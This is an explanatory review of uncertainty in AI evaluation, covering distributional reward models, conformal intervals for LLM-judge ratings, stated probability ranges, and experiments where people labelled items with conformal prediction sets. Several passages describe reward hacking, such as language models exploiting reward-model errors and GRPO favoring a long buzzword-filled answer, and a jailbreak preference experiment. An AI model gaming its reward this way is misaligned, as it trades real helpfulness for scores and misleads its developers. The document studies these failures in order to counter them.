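| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
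| Categorical, scored by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution of scores helped only when the researchers scored responses by its 1st percentile. For example, a harmful response might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful response ranks higher by mean, but the safe one ranks higher by 1st percentile, at −0.2 compared with −2.7.

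The spread also showed that the combined data mixed two objectives. In the mean-and-variance model, differences between the responses' means explained 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

These results show that the spread can detect a conflict between objectives, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents jailbreaks. The relabelling made the conflict sharper than in the original data, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the new scores. The sample is also small, and the best result was 25 harmful choices instead of 47. The categorical model's training included a bonus for spreading out its probabilities, so part of its spread did not come from the annotators.

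### What comparisons cannot reveal

In the opening example, suppose the 40% lost 0.1 instead of 10. The average effect would rise from −3.4 to 0.56, but every annotator would make the same choices. No method can use those choices to distinguish the two cases, however many are collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

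The mean-and-variance model even gets the sign of the mean wrong. The true distribution has a mean of −3.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4, but a response with normally distributed scores and those values would beat the neutral response only 26% of the time. To match the observed 60%, the model must give the response a higher mean than the neutral one.

Recording who made each choice would show that 40% of people dislike the response, but not how much. Identifying the size of the loss takes a common unit of value, which could come from several sources:

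- **Reference outcomes.** If an outcome is worth −5 to everyone, people who lose 10 from the response will prefer that outcome, while people who lose 0.1 will not. The share of people who prefer the response to a reference worth v is the share whose utility exceeds v, so a range of references traces out the whole distribution.
- **Gambles.** Suppose a bonus is worth 1 to everyone. An annotator can choose between the neutral response and a gamble that gives the disputed response with probability q and the bonus otherwise. Someone who loses 10 accepts only if q is below 1/11, and someone who loses 0.1 accepts up to 10/11. This assumes that people maximize expected utility.
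- **Ratings.** Annotators can score each response directly. This identifies the distribution of utilities only if people use the scale in the same way.

Assuming a particular shape for the distribution can replace some of this data. If the utilities of k responses follow independent normal distributions, they have k means and k standard deviations. Shifting or rescaling all utilities together doesn't change any choice, so 2k − 2 numbers remain to be estimated from k(k − 1)/2 preference probabilities, which requires at least four responses. With only two responses per prompt, the model has to generalize from other prompts. Even then, the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the assumed shape fits.

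### Learning distributions from ratings

Distributional preference learning started a line of work on reward distributions. Some later methods still use comparisons. According to Hahami and colleagues, one such method, by Sun and colleagues (2025), outputs a reward distribution for each pair and penalizes the policy for uncertainty. Other methods learn from ratings, which at least contain information about the strength of a preference.

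Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a model to predict quantiles of the ratings. The quantile at level τ is the value that a share τ of ratings fall below. For a rating y and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q

Raising q slightly reduces the training loss by τ per unit of increase for each rating above q and adds 1 − τ per unit for each rating below it. The two effects cancel when a fraction τ of the ratings is below q. If ratings measured utility in the opening example, the quantiles below level 0.40 would be −10 and those above it would be 1. The quantiles would therefore show both the loss of utility and the split into two groups.

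Dorka's model predicts quantiles at 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and code readability. Linear layers on top of a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model produce these predictions. A second network computes a weight for each attribute from the prompt, and the final quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level.

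This last step can hide the kind of conflict the jailbreak experiment exposed. If the model is certain that a response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two have equal weights, every averaged quantile is 0.5. The output distribution then shows complete certainty in a mediocre score. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but a true mixture would put half its weight on 0 and half on 1.

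On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one value per attribute. Dorka suspects the quantile model handles conflicting ratings better. The difference is too small to establish this, and the benchmark uses only the mean of the distribution.

To test the full distribution, Dorka trained one language model on the mean reward and another on the average of −exp(−λr), where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty for low values. This average ranks responses in the same order as the pessimistic reward with β = 1/λ. The second language model had higher values at the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25 and a similar mean. However, these values came from the same reward model used in training. Language models easily exploit errors in the reward model they are trained on, so this result is little evidence that people would see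 fewer bad responses.

#### Predicting a mean and a variance

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, predict a normal distribution for each attribute and compare two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the rating y, which apart from a constant is

log s + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

If similar responses receive different ratings, this loss is lowest when s² equals the ratings' average squared distance from μ. On ratings of 1 and −10 in the proportions given in the opening, the model would learn the correct mean of −3.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4, but its output would not show that people fall into two camps.

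The second loss is the squared distance between the rating and a score sampled at random from the predicted distribution. Any spread adds to the expected loss, so the best spread is zero, as with Dirichlet networks trained without a penalty. Lou and colleagues derive this effect and report that the spread shrank to about 0.01 during training. They suggest that the remaining spread indicates how familiar an input is, but nothing in the loss enforces this.

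The loss that eliminates the spread gave better RewardBench scores:

| Model | Starting from FsfairX | Starting from Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| Retrained to output single scores | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| Distribution, sampled squared error | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Distribution, log-likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |

The log-likelihood version kept a useful spread but was slightly less accurate than a model that outputs single scores. A higher benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a distributional reward model's distributions are right.

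Lou and colleagues used the log-likelihood version in their tests of uncertainty. In one test, they trained a language model on pairs of its own responses that the reward model had ranked. Training on only the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty worked much better than training on all of them, which could make the language model worse than before. In another test, reinforcement learning without an uncertainty penalty produced a model that beat the original in 60.2% of comparisons, and penalizing highly uncertain responses raised this rate. GPT-4 judged the responses, so this is stronger evidence than Dorka's.

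### Using the spread in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt. It calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate the danger with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good response gets a reward of 8, while a long one full of buzzwords gets 20. The group mean is 9, so their advantages are −0.15 and 1.66, and training favors the long response.

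Their remedy has two parts. First, a quantile model learns from ratings and uses the median as its reward. A variant of conformal prediction then turns the quantiles into an interval:

1. Predict K + 1 evenly spaced quantiles, which divide the range of ratings into K segments.
2. For each m from 1 to K, find the narrowest run of m neighbouring segments.
3. Score each calibration case by the smallest m whose run contains the actual rating.
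4. Choose the threshold from these scores as in split conformal prediction, and use the narrowest run of that many segments for each new response.

Suppose the quantiles are 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The narrowest runs of one, two and three segments are 4 to 5, 4 to 7 and 4 to 9. A rating of 6 has a score of 2, and a threshold of 3 gives an interval from 4 to 9.

Pan and colleagues claim the usual coverage guarantee for exchangeable data, but their proof requires the narrowest run of each length to contain the narrowest shorter runs. This can fail when opinion is split. With quantiles of 0, 1, 6, 7.5 and 9, the narrowest single segment goes from 0 to 1, while the narrowest run of two goes from 6 to 9. A rating of 0.5 has a score of 1, but the interval for a threshold of 2 excludes it. A second theorem guarantees coverage for individual responses, but only in the limit of infinite data, and only if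 the distribution has a single peak and the learned quantiles converge to the true ones.

The second part converts the interval's width into a noise variance v for each response. It then estimates how much of the variance in the group's rewards is real:

S = max(0, group variance − average v) + a tiny constant

new advantage = S / (S + v) · (reward − group mean) / √S

The first factor is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one.

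In the example, the group variance is about 44. If v is 81 for the long response and 1 for the other three, then S is 23. The long response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.51, as intended. But the good response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.20, because the unreliable reward still raises the group mean. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would address this.

The method can also erase the training signal. If v were 180 for the long response, the average noise would exceed the group variance, and all four advantages would be close to zero. The formula for v makes this more likely because it produces a noise variance four times too large. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but a normal distribution's 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide.

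On three data sets, Pan and colleagues compared the reward model with twelve other uncertainty methods, including ensembles, dropout and several kinds of conformal prediction. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured how well the predicted rewards matched the ratings. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

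| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best of the twelve | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| New method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The new method also had the lowest squared error on each data set. The error fell slightly on HelpSteer, from 0.396 to 0.387, and much more on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.042 to 0.013.

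These figures reflect both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and each method selected its own half of the responses. They don't show whether the intervals have the promised coverage. More importantly, all the experiments test predictions of ratings in fixed data sets. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they leave tests with reinforcement learning to future work. The new advantage formula, which was the reason for estimating the intervals, therefore remains untested.

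### What the spread means

A distribution of ratings can be wide because people disagree about a response, because the same person rates it inconsistently, or because the model can't tell good responses from bad ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread of their predicted scores to cover the first two, and it may remain even with unlimited data. Dorka also aims to model aleatoric uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* puts models that predict a mean and variance in the same category. But some of Dorka's training ratings come from AI systems, as in UltraFeedback, so the spread of those ratings isn't a direct measure of disagreement among people.

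Lou and colleagues also call their predicted variance aleatoric and use the gaps between three such models to measure epistemic uncertainty. But their own test suggests that the variance includes epistemic uncertainty too. It rose sharply on multiplication problems, which they used as unfamiliar inputs. The examples they print, such as 233 × 6124 = 1426892, are correct, so competent annotators would have little to disagree about.

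Pan and colleagues treat the width of the interval as error in the reward. This is wrong if people disagree in a predictable way. A model might predict with almost no error that half of annotators rate a response 2 and the other half rate it 8. The interval would be wide, although more data would hardly change the model's output.

Hahami and colleagues note that a variance penalty helps against reward hacking only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. Penalizing disagreement among people instead favors responses that few people dislike. This may be sensible for a chatbot, but it does not protect against errors the reward model makes with high confidence.

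Repeated ratings can separate the causes. Suppose the model predicts the same distribution for a group of responses, and their ratings have a variance of 4. As with two labels per X-ray, the covariance between two people's ratings of the same response measures the differences between responses that the model misses. If one person rates each response twice without remembering the first rating, the covariance also includes stable differences between people. If these covariances are 1 and 3, then 1 unit of variance comes from differences the model misses, 2 from disagreement between people and 1 from inconsistency in each person's ratings. Dorka proposes training on the raw, conflicting ratings of each response instead of majority labels, which would preserve the data for comparing different people's ratings.

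## Ranges from language models: judge scores and stated probabilities

Developers often ask a general language model, called an LLM judge in this role, to rate responses instead of training a reward model. The prompt contains a text, a rubric and a scale such as 1 to 5, and the model outputs a rating. Developers can compute an interval around that rating from the model's token probabilities. They can also ask a language model to state a range of probabilities, but that range is generated text like any other answer.

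### What the rating tokens show

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has a logit for every token that could come next. At the position of the rating, a softmax over the logits of "1" to "5" gives a distribution over ratings from a single run. Here are three invented examples:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Top rating | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
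| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | 3.3 |

C ranks first by top rating, with A and B tied, but A ranks first by mean, with B and C tied. Only the full distribution shows that C's probability is split between the two ends of the scale.

*TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the mean because it separates responses that share a top rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested the mean and found it more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. With the mean, judges that rated immediately beat judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 comparisons. A plausible reason is that the written reasoning commits the judge to a rating, so little spread remains in the token probabilities.

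A judge's rating of the same response can also vary between runs, which a single run doesn't show. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings per response and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating.

These probabilities describe what the judge is likely to write, which may differ from how people would rate the text. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) therefore defines a separate human distribution, the share of annotators who chose each rating, and tries to bring the judge's distribution closer to it.

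### Conformal intervals for a judge's ratings

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human ratings to turn the logits into intervals. Their main procedure works as follows:

1. Prompt the judge to reason and then rate, and record the logits of the five rating tokens.
2. Fit a model that predicts human ratings from these logits.
3. Use split conformal prediction to turn its predictions into intervals with 90% coverage.
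4. Round each end of the interval to the nearest possible rating.

They compared nine conformal methods and three judges, all released in 2024 or early 2025. One data set, SummEval, has 1,600 summaries, each rated by three people on four qualities. The target is the average of the three ratings, so the possible values run from 1 to 5 in steps of a third. The other tasks, from a collection called ROSCOE, have about 200 pieces of written reasoning each, with whole-number ratings. They used a random half of each data set for calibration and the other half for testing, and repeated the split 30 times.

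The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini with R2CCP, which Sheng and colleagues consider the best compromise between width and coverage. R2CCP predicts a probability for each small segment of the scale and keeps the most probable segments.

| Task | Width after rounding | Coverage before rounding | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.68 | 91% | 92% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.62 | 90% | 93% |
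| Summaries: fluency | 0.91 | 89% | 91% |
| Summaries: relevance | 1.97 | 90% | 93% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.93 | 86% | 89% |
| Reasoning: DROP | 2.41 | 85% | 89% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 1.71 | 84% | 90% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 2.09 | 85% | 87% |

The whole scale is only 4 points wide, so an interval of 2.62 excludes little.

Rounding raises coverage because it can add possible ratings to an interval but never remove one. On the scale of thirds, an interval from 4.4 to 4.9 contains only 4.67, but rounding turns it into 4.33 to 5, which contains three possible ratings. An endpoint that moves inward stops at the nearest possible rating, so the interval loses none. Inward and outward moves roughly cancel, so the average width hardly changes even though the intervals contain more ratings.

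Sheng and colleagues suggest that coverage is low on the reasoning tasks because those datasets are small. But valid split conformal prediction reaches 90% coverage on average with any number of calibration cases, so a shortfall that persists over 30 random splits suggests another cause. Using the same cases to fit the model and set the threshold would lower coverage. Small numerical errors at the ends of the intervals would too, and Sheng and colleagues show several ratings that lie just outside their intervals.

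The fluency intervals may be narrow because people give nearly every summary a similar fluency rating. A model fitted to such ratings can produce narrow intervals even if the judge's scores add little information. The paper interprets the narrow intervals as a sign that the judges are confident, which seems wrong. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the human ratings, compared with 0.45 for coherence, yet the fluency intervals were about a third as wide as the coherence intervals.

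#### The midpoint and the raw score

The midpoint of the interval was much closer to the human ratings than the judge's raw score was. For fluency, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the mean squared error was 3.91 for the raw score, 3.41 for the probability-weighted mean and 0.44 for the midpoint.

The comparison gives the midpoint an advantage, since it comes from a model fitted to human ratings and the other two scores do not. If a judge always rates two points too low, any method fitted to human ratings will learn to add two. An ordinary regression on the same logits would be a fairer baseline. Rank correlations, which ignore such constant errors, were mixed. For coherence, the midpoint of the rounded interval scored 0.66 and the weighted mean 0.60 with one judge, but both scored 0.51 with GPT-4o mini. For relevance with GPT-4o mini, the midpoint was slightly worse.

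Sheng and colleagues also showed a judge the interval and asked it to rate the text again. If its first rating was outside the interval, it often repeated that rating. When the prompt allowed fractions, it usually moved its rating to the nearest end, for example from 4 to 4.33 for an interval of 4.33 to 5. This looks more like adjusting the rating to fit the interval than reassessing the text.

### Intervals from several judges

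*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends the method to several judges. It computes a conformal interval for each judge, then averages the lower ends and the upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past. Finally, it uses separate human-rated cases to find a constant that widens every combined interval enough to restore 90% coverage.

Liu wants the intervals to reflect differences between judges, but averaging the endpoints doesn't do this. If one judge gives 1 to 2 and another gives 4 to 5, the equally weighted average is 2.5 to 3.5, the same as if both judges had given 2.5 to 3.5. The final widening doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is the same for every item.

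The results are also hard to reconcile with the method. For consistency with R2CCP, the three single judges have widths of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.59 and coverages of 92.15%, 91.57% and 91.83%. The combined interval has a width of 0.65 and a coverage of 91.85%, exactly the averages of those figures. Many other combined results are equally close to the average. Combining real intervals would not normally produce such matches, because when one judge's interval is too high and another's is too low, their average can contain a rating that both missed. The single-judge figures also match those of Sheng and colleagues to the last digit, although Liu describes a different split of the data.

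Some combined intervals have far lower coverage than Liu's theorem guarantees. On CosmosQA, one method reached only 74.0% before rounding. Liu counts this as an improvement because one judge alone reached 72.65%, but another alone reached 76.5%, so these figures are poor evidence that using several judges makes the intervals more reliable.

### The interval covers a human rating

A 90% interval in this work covers the rating that people would give, so it widens when people are inconsistent. Suppose individual ratings of a summary vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Even someone who knew this distribution exactly would need an interval about 3.0 wide to cover 90% of single ratings. The interval would be about 1.7 wide for the average of three ratings and about 0.5 wide for the average of thirty. A developer can therefore get much narrower intervals from the same judge by hiring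 more annotators.

The guarantee also applies only to ratings collected in the same way as the calibration ratings. Sheng and colleagues warn that if teachers underrate essays in a certain style, intervals calibrated on their ratings will reproduce the bias.

An average can also be a strange target when opinion is split. If half of people rate a response 2 and the other half rate it 5, the average of three random ratings is 3 or 4 in three quarters of cases. An interval from 3 to 4 would usually cover the average, although nobody rated the response 3 or 4.

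### Items with several defensible ratings

A single annotator may also find more than one rating reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where the annotator must pick one option, with response sets, where the annotator marks every option that seems reasonable. The paper's model separates three reasons ratings differ: people interpret the task differently, make mistakes, and choose differently when several options seem right.

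Forced choices can hide the response sets. Suppose 30% of annotators consider a comment toxic, 40% consider it not toxic, and 30% find both answers reasonable but pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. The forced-choice data show 30% "toxic", the same as if the other 70% had rejected that label. But 60% of annotators accept the label in the first case, compared with 30% in the second. A platform that hides comments when at least half of annotators accept the label "toxic" should hide this one only in the first case.

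Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if annotators make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only if every possible set has its own option. With two possible answers, adding a "maybe" option for people who find both reasonable would be enough. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

They also tested five judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. The data contain only forced choices, so they had to assume a value for β, the probability that someone who didn't choose "toxic" would still find that label reasonable. The table shows how often two of the judges made the same decision as the annotators about whether to hide a comment:

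| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

The usual method, which counts agreement with the most common forced choice, selects Sonnet at every value of β. The best judge therefore depends on β, which can't be determined from the ratings. A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

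### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

Closed models may not expose their logits, but anyone can prompt them to state their confidence. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask for two probabilities per answer, following the theory behind credal sets. Their prompt defines the lower probability as the smallest the model considers plausible and the upper probability as the largest it considers defensible.

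At least one probability distribution must fit all the ranges, so the lower probabilities must add up to at most 1 and the upper ones to at least 1. The program repeats the question until the lower probabilities pass, but it doesn't check the upper ones. Ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.1 to 0.2 and 0 to 0.05 for the only three possible answers would therefore pass, although the upper probabilities add up to only 0.95. The width of the range measures the uncertainty about a single answer. For a whole question, the measure is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, which is 0.4 in this example.

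#### An artificial task

Yang and colleagues first used a puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to infer a rule from examples. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and then shifted the whole string by one position. As noise, each output letter in the examples had a chance of appearing in lower case, but scoring ignored case.

With 80 examples, more noise lowered the model's single stated confidence but hardly changed the width of its ranges. With the noise fixed at 25%, adding examples reduced the model's errors and narrowed its ranges, but its single confidence didn't reflect the improvement. Yang and colleagues conclude that the width of a range tracks what the model has yet to learn, while a single confidence mixes this with noise.

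The narrowing range is encouraging, but the single confidence value may also have been right. They calculate that the most likely exact spelling of a four-letter answer has a probability of only 0.316 at this noise level. Unless the prompt explained that capitalization didn't matter, even a model that knew the rule perfectly should have reported low confidence in any one spelling.

#### Real questions

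They then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three question sets in which each question has one correct answer. The table shows the AUC, here the probability that a wrong answer gets higher uncertainty than a correct one. In the "four answers" method, the model gives four possible answers and its confidence in each, but the method uses only the confidence in the top one.

| Questions | GPT-5: single confidence | GPT-5: four answers | GPT-5: range width | Gemini: single confidence | Gemini: four answers | Gemini: range width |
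|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 |

For GPT-5, the range and the single confidence differed by no more than repeated runs did. For Gemini, the range was better by 0.04 to 0.05, but asking for four answers alone achieved part of that gain on two of the three sets.

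Width may predict errors partly because it reflects ordinary confidence. A range around 0.97 can extend upwards by only 0.03, while one around 0.6 can extend upwards by 0.4. So even Gemini's result doesn't show that width contains separate information about how well founded a probability is. Comparing answers whose ranges have the same midpoint but different widths would test whether it does.

### Report or imitation

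*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper advocating a rival kind of model, dismisses stated confidence as just more generated text. It argues that language models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do so.

Some evidence fits the view that language models copy how people report confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidences stated by models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, much like human estimates, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Confidences reported this way can still be informative. The same study found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, and rounding 83% to 85% loses little information.

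A better test is whether intervals contain the true value as often as their stated confidence level implies, and models do badly on it. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models to estimate quantities and give 99% intervals. On average, the intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time. They suggest this happens because models behave as if they ignored the tails of their own distributions. Conformal adjustment raised coverage to 99% and cut the average interval score (the width plus a penalty for misses) by 54%.

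Yang and colleagues' probability ranges haven't been tested in an equivalent way. The AUC measures only how well the widths rank the answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify their assumption that stated uncertainty is roughly rational. A first step would be to apply the group check for credal sets, comparing the average bounds with the share of correct answers.

For now, the evidence supports using a stated range as a rough signal of which answers are more likely to be wrong. Its endpoints shouldn't be used as probabilities until someone has checked them on similar questions.

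## Experiments in which people saw sets or ranges

The tests described so far compare a model's output with labels or ratings, so they don't show whether the output helps the person who reads it. Three large experiments tested whether prediction sets help people by having them label images or text with different kinds of assistance. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in studies, so the results may not apply to experts.

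### Conformal sets and fixed lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomized trial, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. It had three tasks:

- **ObjectNet:** name the object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing from 20 labels.
- **GoEmotions:** choose which of 10 labels best describes the emotion in a Reddit comment.
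- **Few-NERD:** say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company or a politician, choosing from 20 labels.

For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the classifier's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set of varying size. The displays stated how often such sets contain the correct label, but gave no probabilities or ranking. Participants practised on 20 examples, then labelled 100 photographs or 50 texts and learned the correct answer after each one.

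To make the two kinds of set comparable, the researchers measured how often the top three labels did not include the correct one on calibration data, and used that rate as the target error rate for the conformal sets.

| | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier's top label | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of the top three labels | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
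| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of three labels compared with no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The effects are differences in average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between participants. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On GoEmotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists of three labels. The tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values but leave all three below 0.05. The conformal sets contained the correct label slightly less often than the fixed lists did, so better coverage can't explain the gain.

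Cresswell and colleagues departed from their published plan in two ways. They replaced one data set after finding that many of its tweets weren't in English, and they compared pairs of groups directly instead of using an analysis of variance. Neither change seems likely to have produced the result.

A set narrows the options but also takes time to read, and its effect on speed was unclear. On Few-NERD, people with conformal sets were much faster than both other groups. On the other two tasks, no difference in speed was statistically significant, though the people without help were fastest on GoEmotions.

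On ObjectNet, every group, including the one without help, was more accurate than the classifier's top label. On GoEmotions and Few-NERD, the classifier alone was more accurate than every group. Even with conformal sets, people scored 8 points below it on GoEmotions. The trial shows that conformal sets help people more than fixed lists do, but a developer who only wanted accurate labels for GoEmotions and Few-NERD would have done better to use the classifier alone.

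A weak classifier can also mislead people. On ObjectNet, people shown conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects the classifier handled badly, such as bandages and batteries. On other objects, such as backpacks and books, people with sets sometimes did better than both the classifier and people working alone.

### Why conformal sets helped

The conformal sets were smaller on average than the fixed lists, and their size indicated how uncertain the classifier was. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to both differences, but their design can't separate the effects.

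Suppose the classifier is almost certain that a comment expresses gratitude. The conformal set contains only "gratitude", while the fixed list might contain "admiration", "gratitude" and "love". Someone who sees the conformal set may choose "gratitude" because it is the only suggestion or because they infer that the classifier is confident, and their answer is the same either way. A set with one label also reveals the classifier's top choice, which an unranked list of three does not. Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one label, which fits all three explanations.

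A follow-up experiment on GoEmotions used the same classifier but adjusted the procedure to produce larger sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. At any given set size, people were about as accurate as before, but there were fewer sets with one label. This supports making sets small, but not conclusively, because a set with one label is also the clearest signal of confidence. The drop in accuracy is also only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

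A better test would add a group that always sees three labels and a note on the case's difficulty for the classifier. Comparing this group with the group that sees three labels without the note would isolate the effect of signaling uncertainty, and comparing it with the conformal group would show how much the shorter list adds.

Cresswell and colleagues also suggest that varying set sizes help people judge when to trust a set. People with conformal sets chose a label from the set about as often as the stated coverage, while people with fixed lists did so more often. On GoEmotions, where the stated coverage was 92%, people with conformal sets chose from the set 92% of the time and people with fixed lists 94%. But the fixed lists contained the correct label in 94.4% of test cases, so reliance on them also matched their real coverage. Matching rates don't prove good judgement, since a person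 could reject the right number of sets but the wrong ones.

### Sets and displays with probabilities

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared sets with displays that included probabilities. They divided 600 people equally among four conditions:

- no predictions
- the classifier's top label with its probability
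- the top ten labels with their probabilities
- a conformal set with 95% target coverage, sorted by the classifier's confidence but without probabilities

Each person labelled 16 images and earned $0.25 for each correct answer. People could search the full list of 1,000 possible labels if they disagreed with the suggestions. Twelve of the 16 images were unlike the calibration data because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost.

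The researchers called an image easy if the classifier's logarithmic loss on it was at most 0.72, meaning it gave the correct label a probability of at least about 49%. The top label was correct for every easy image in the experiment. On easy corrupted images, people's accuracy was 89.6% with the top label, 85.7% with ten labels and 79.5% with the set. All three displays contained the correct label, so the extra options in the sets probably distracted people. The sets' lack of probabilities may also have lowered accuracy.

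Sets did better on hard images. For hard images without corruption and with relatively small sets, averaging 8 labels, accuracy was 74.2% with the set, 64.5% with ten labels and 55.6% with one. For those with larger sets, averaging about 50 labels, accuracy with the set was only 52.8%. The table shows the results for hard corrupted images and for all images together:

| | No predictions | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
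|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard corrupted images, about 30 labels per set: accuracy | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Share of displays with the correct label | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Hard corrupted images, about 91 labels per set: accuracy | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
| Share of displays with the correct label | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| All images: accuracy | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

On hard corrupted images, the sets outperformed the other two displays mainly because they contained the correct label far more often. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this coverage on corrupted images, since they aren't exchangeable with the calibration data. Coverage stayed high because the sets grew so much, but the researchers found it was closer to 80% in other samples of corrupted images. If a shift made the classifier confidently wrong, the sets would stay small and this advantage could disappear.

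The overall difference between the three displays is small and depends on the mix of images. Half the images were hard and three quarters were corrupted. Most real collections contain more easy images, on which the top label did better. The mix also explains why people with any of the displays beat the classifier, whose top label was correct for only about 57.5% of the images each person saw.

#### Reliance on the display

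People who saw sets relied on them heavily. For corrupted images, 48% of them chose every answer from the displayed labels, compared with 25% of those who saw ten labels and 3% of those who saw one. But on the hard corrupted images with the largest sets, people who saw no predictions did just as well. When people with sets mislabelled an uncorrupted image, the set contained the correct label 60% of the time.

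Participants were poor judges of how much a display helped them. When asked how much they would pay to use the same display again, they offered an average of $1.70 to $1.84, though the displays had increased their earnings by only $0.86 to $0.98. Conformal sets led to the largest gain but not the highest offers.

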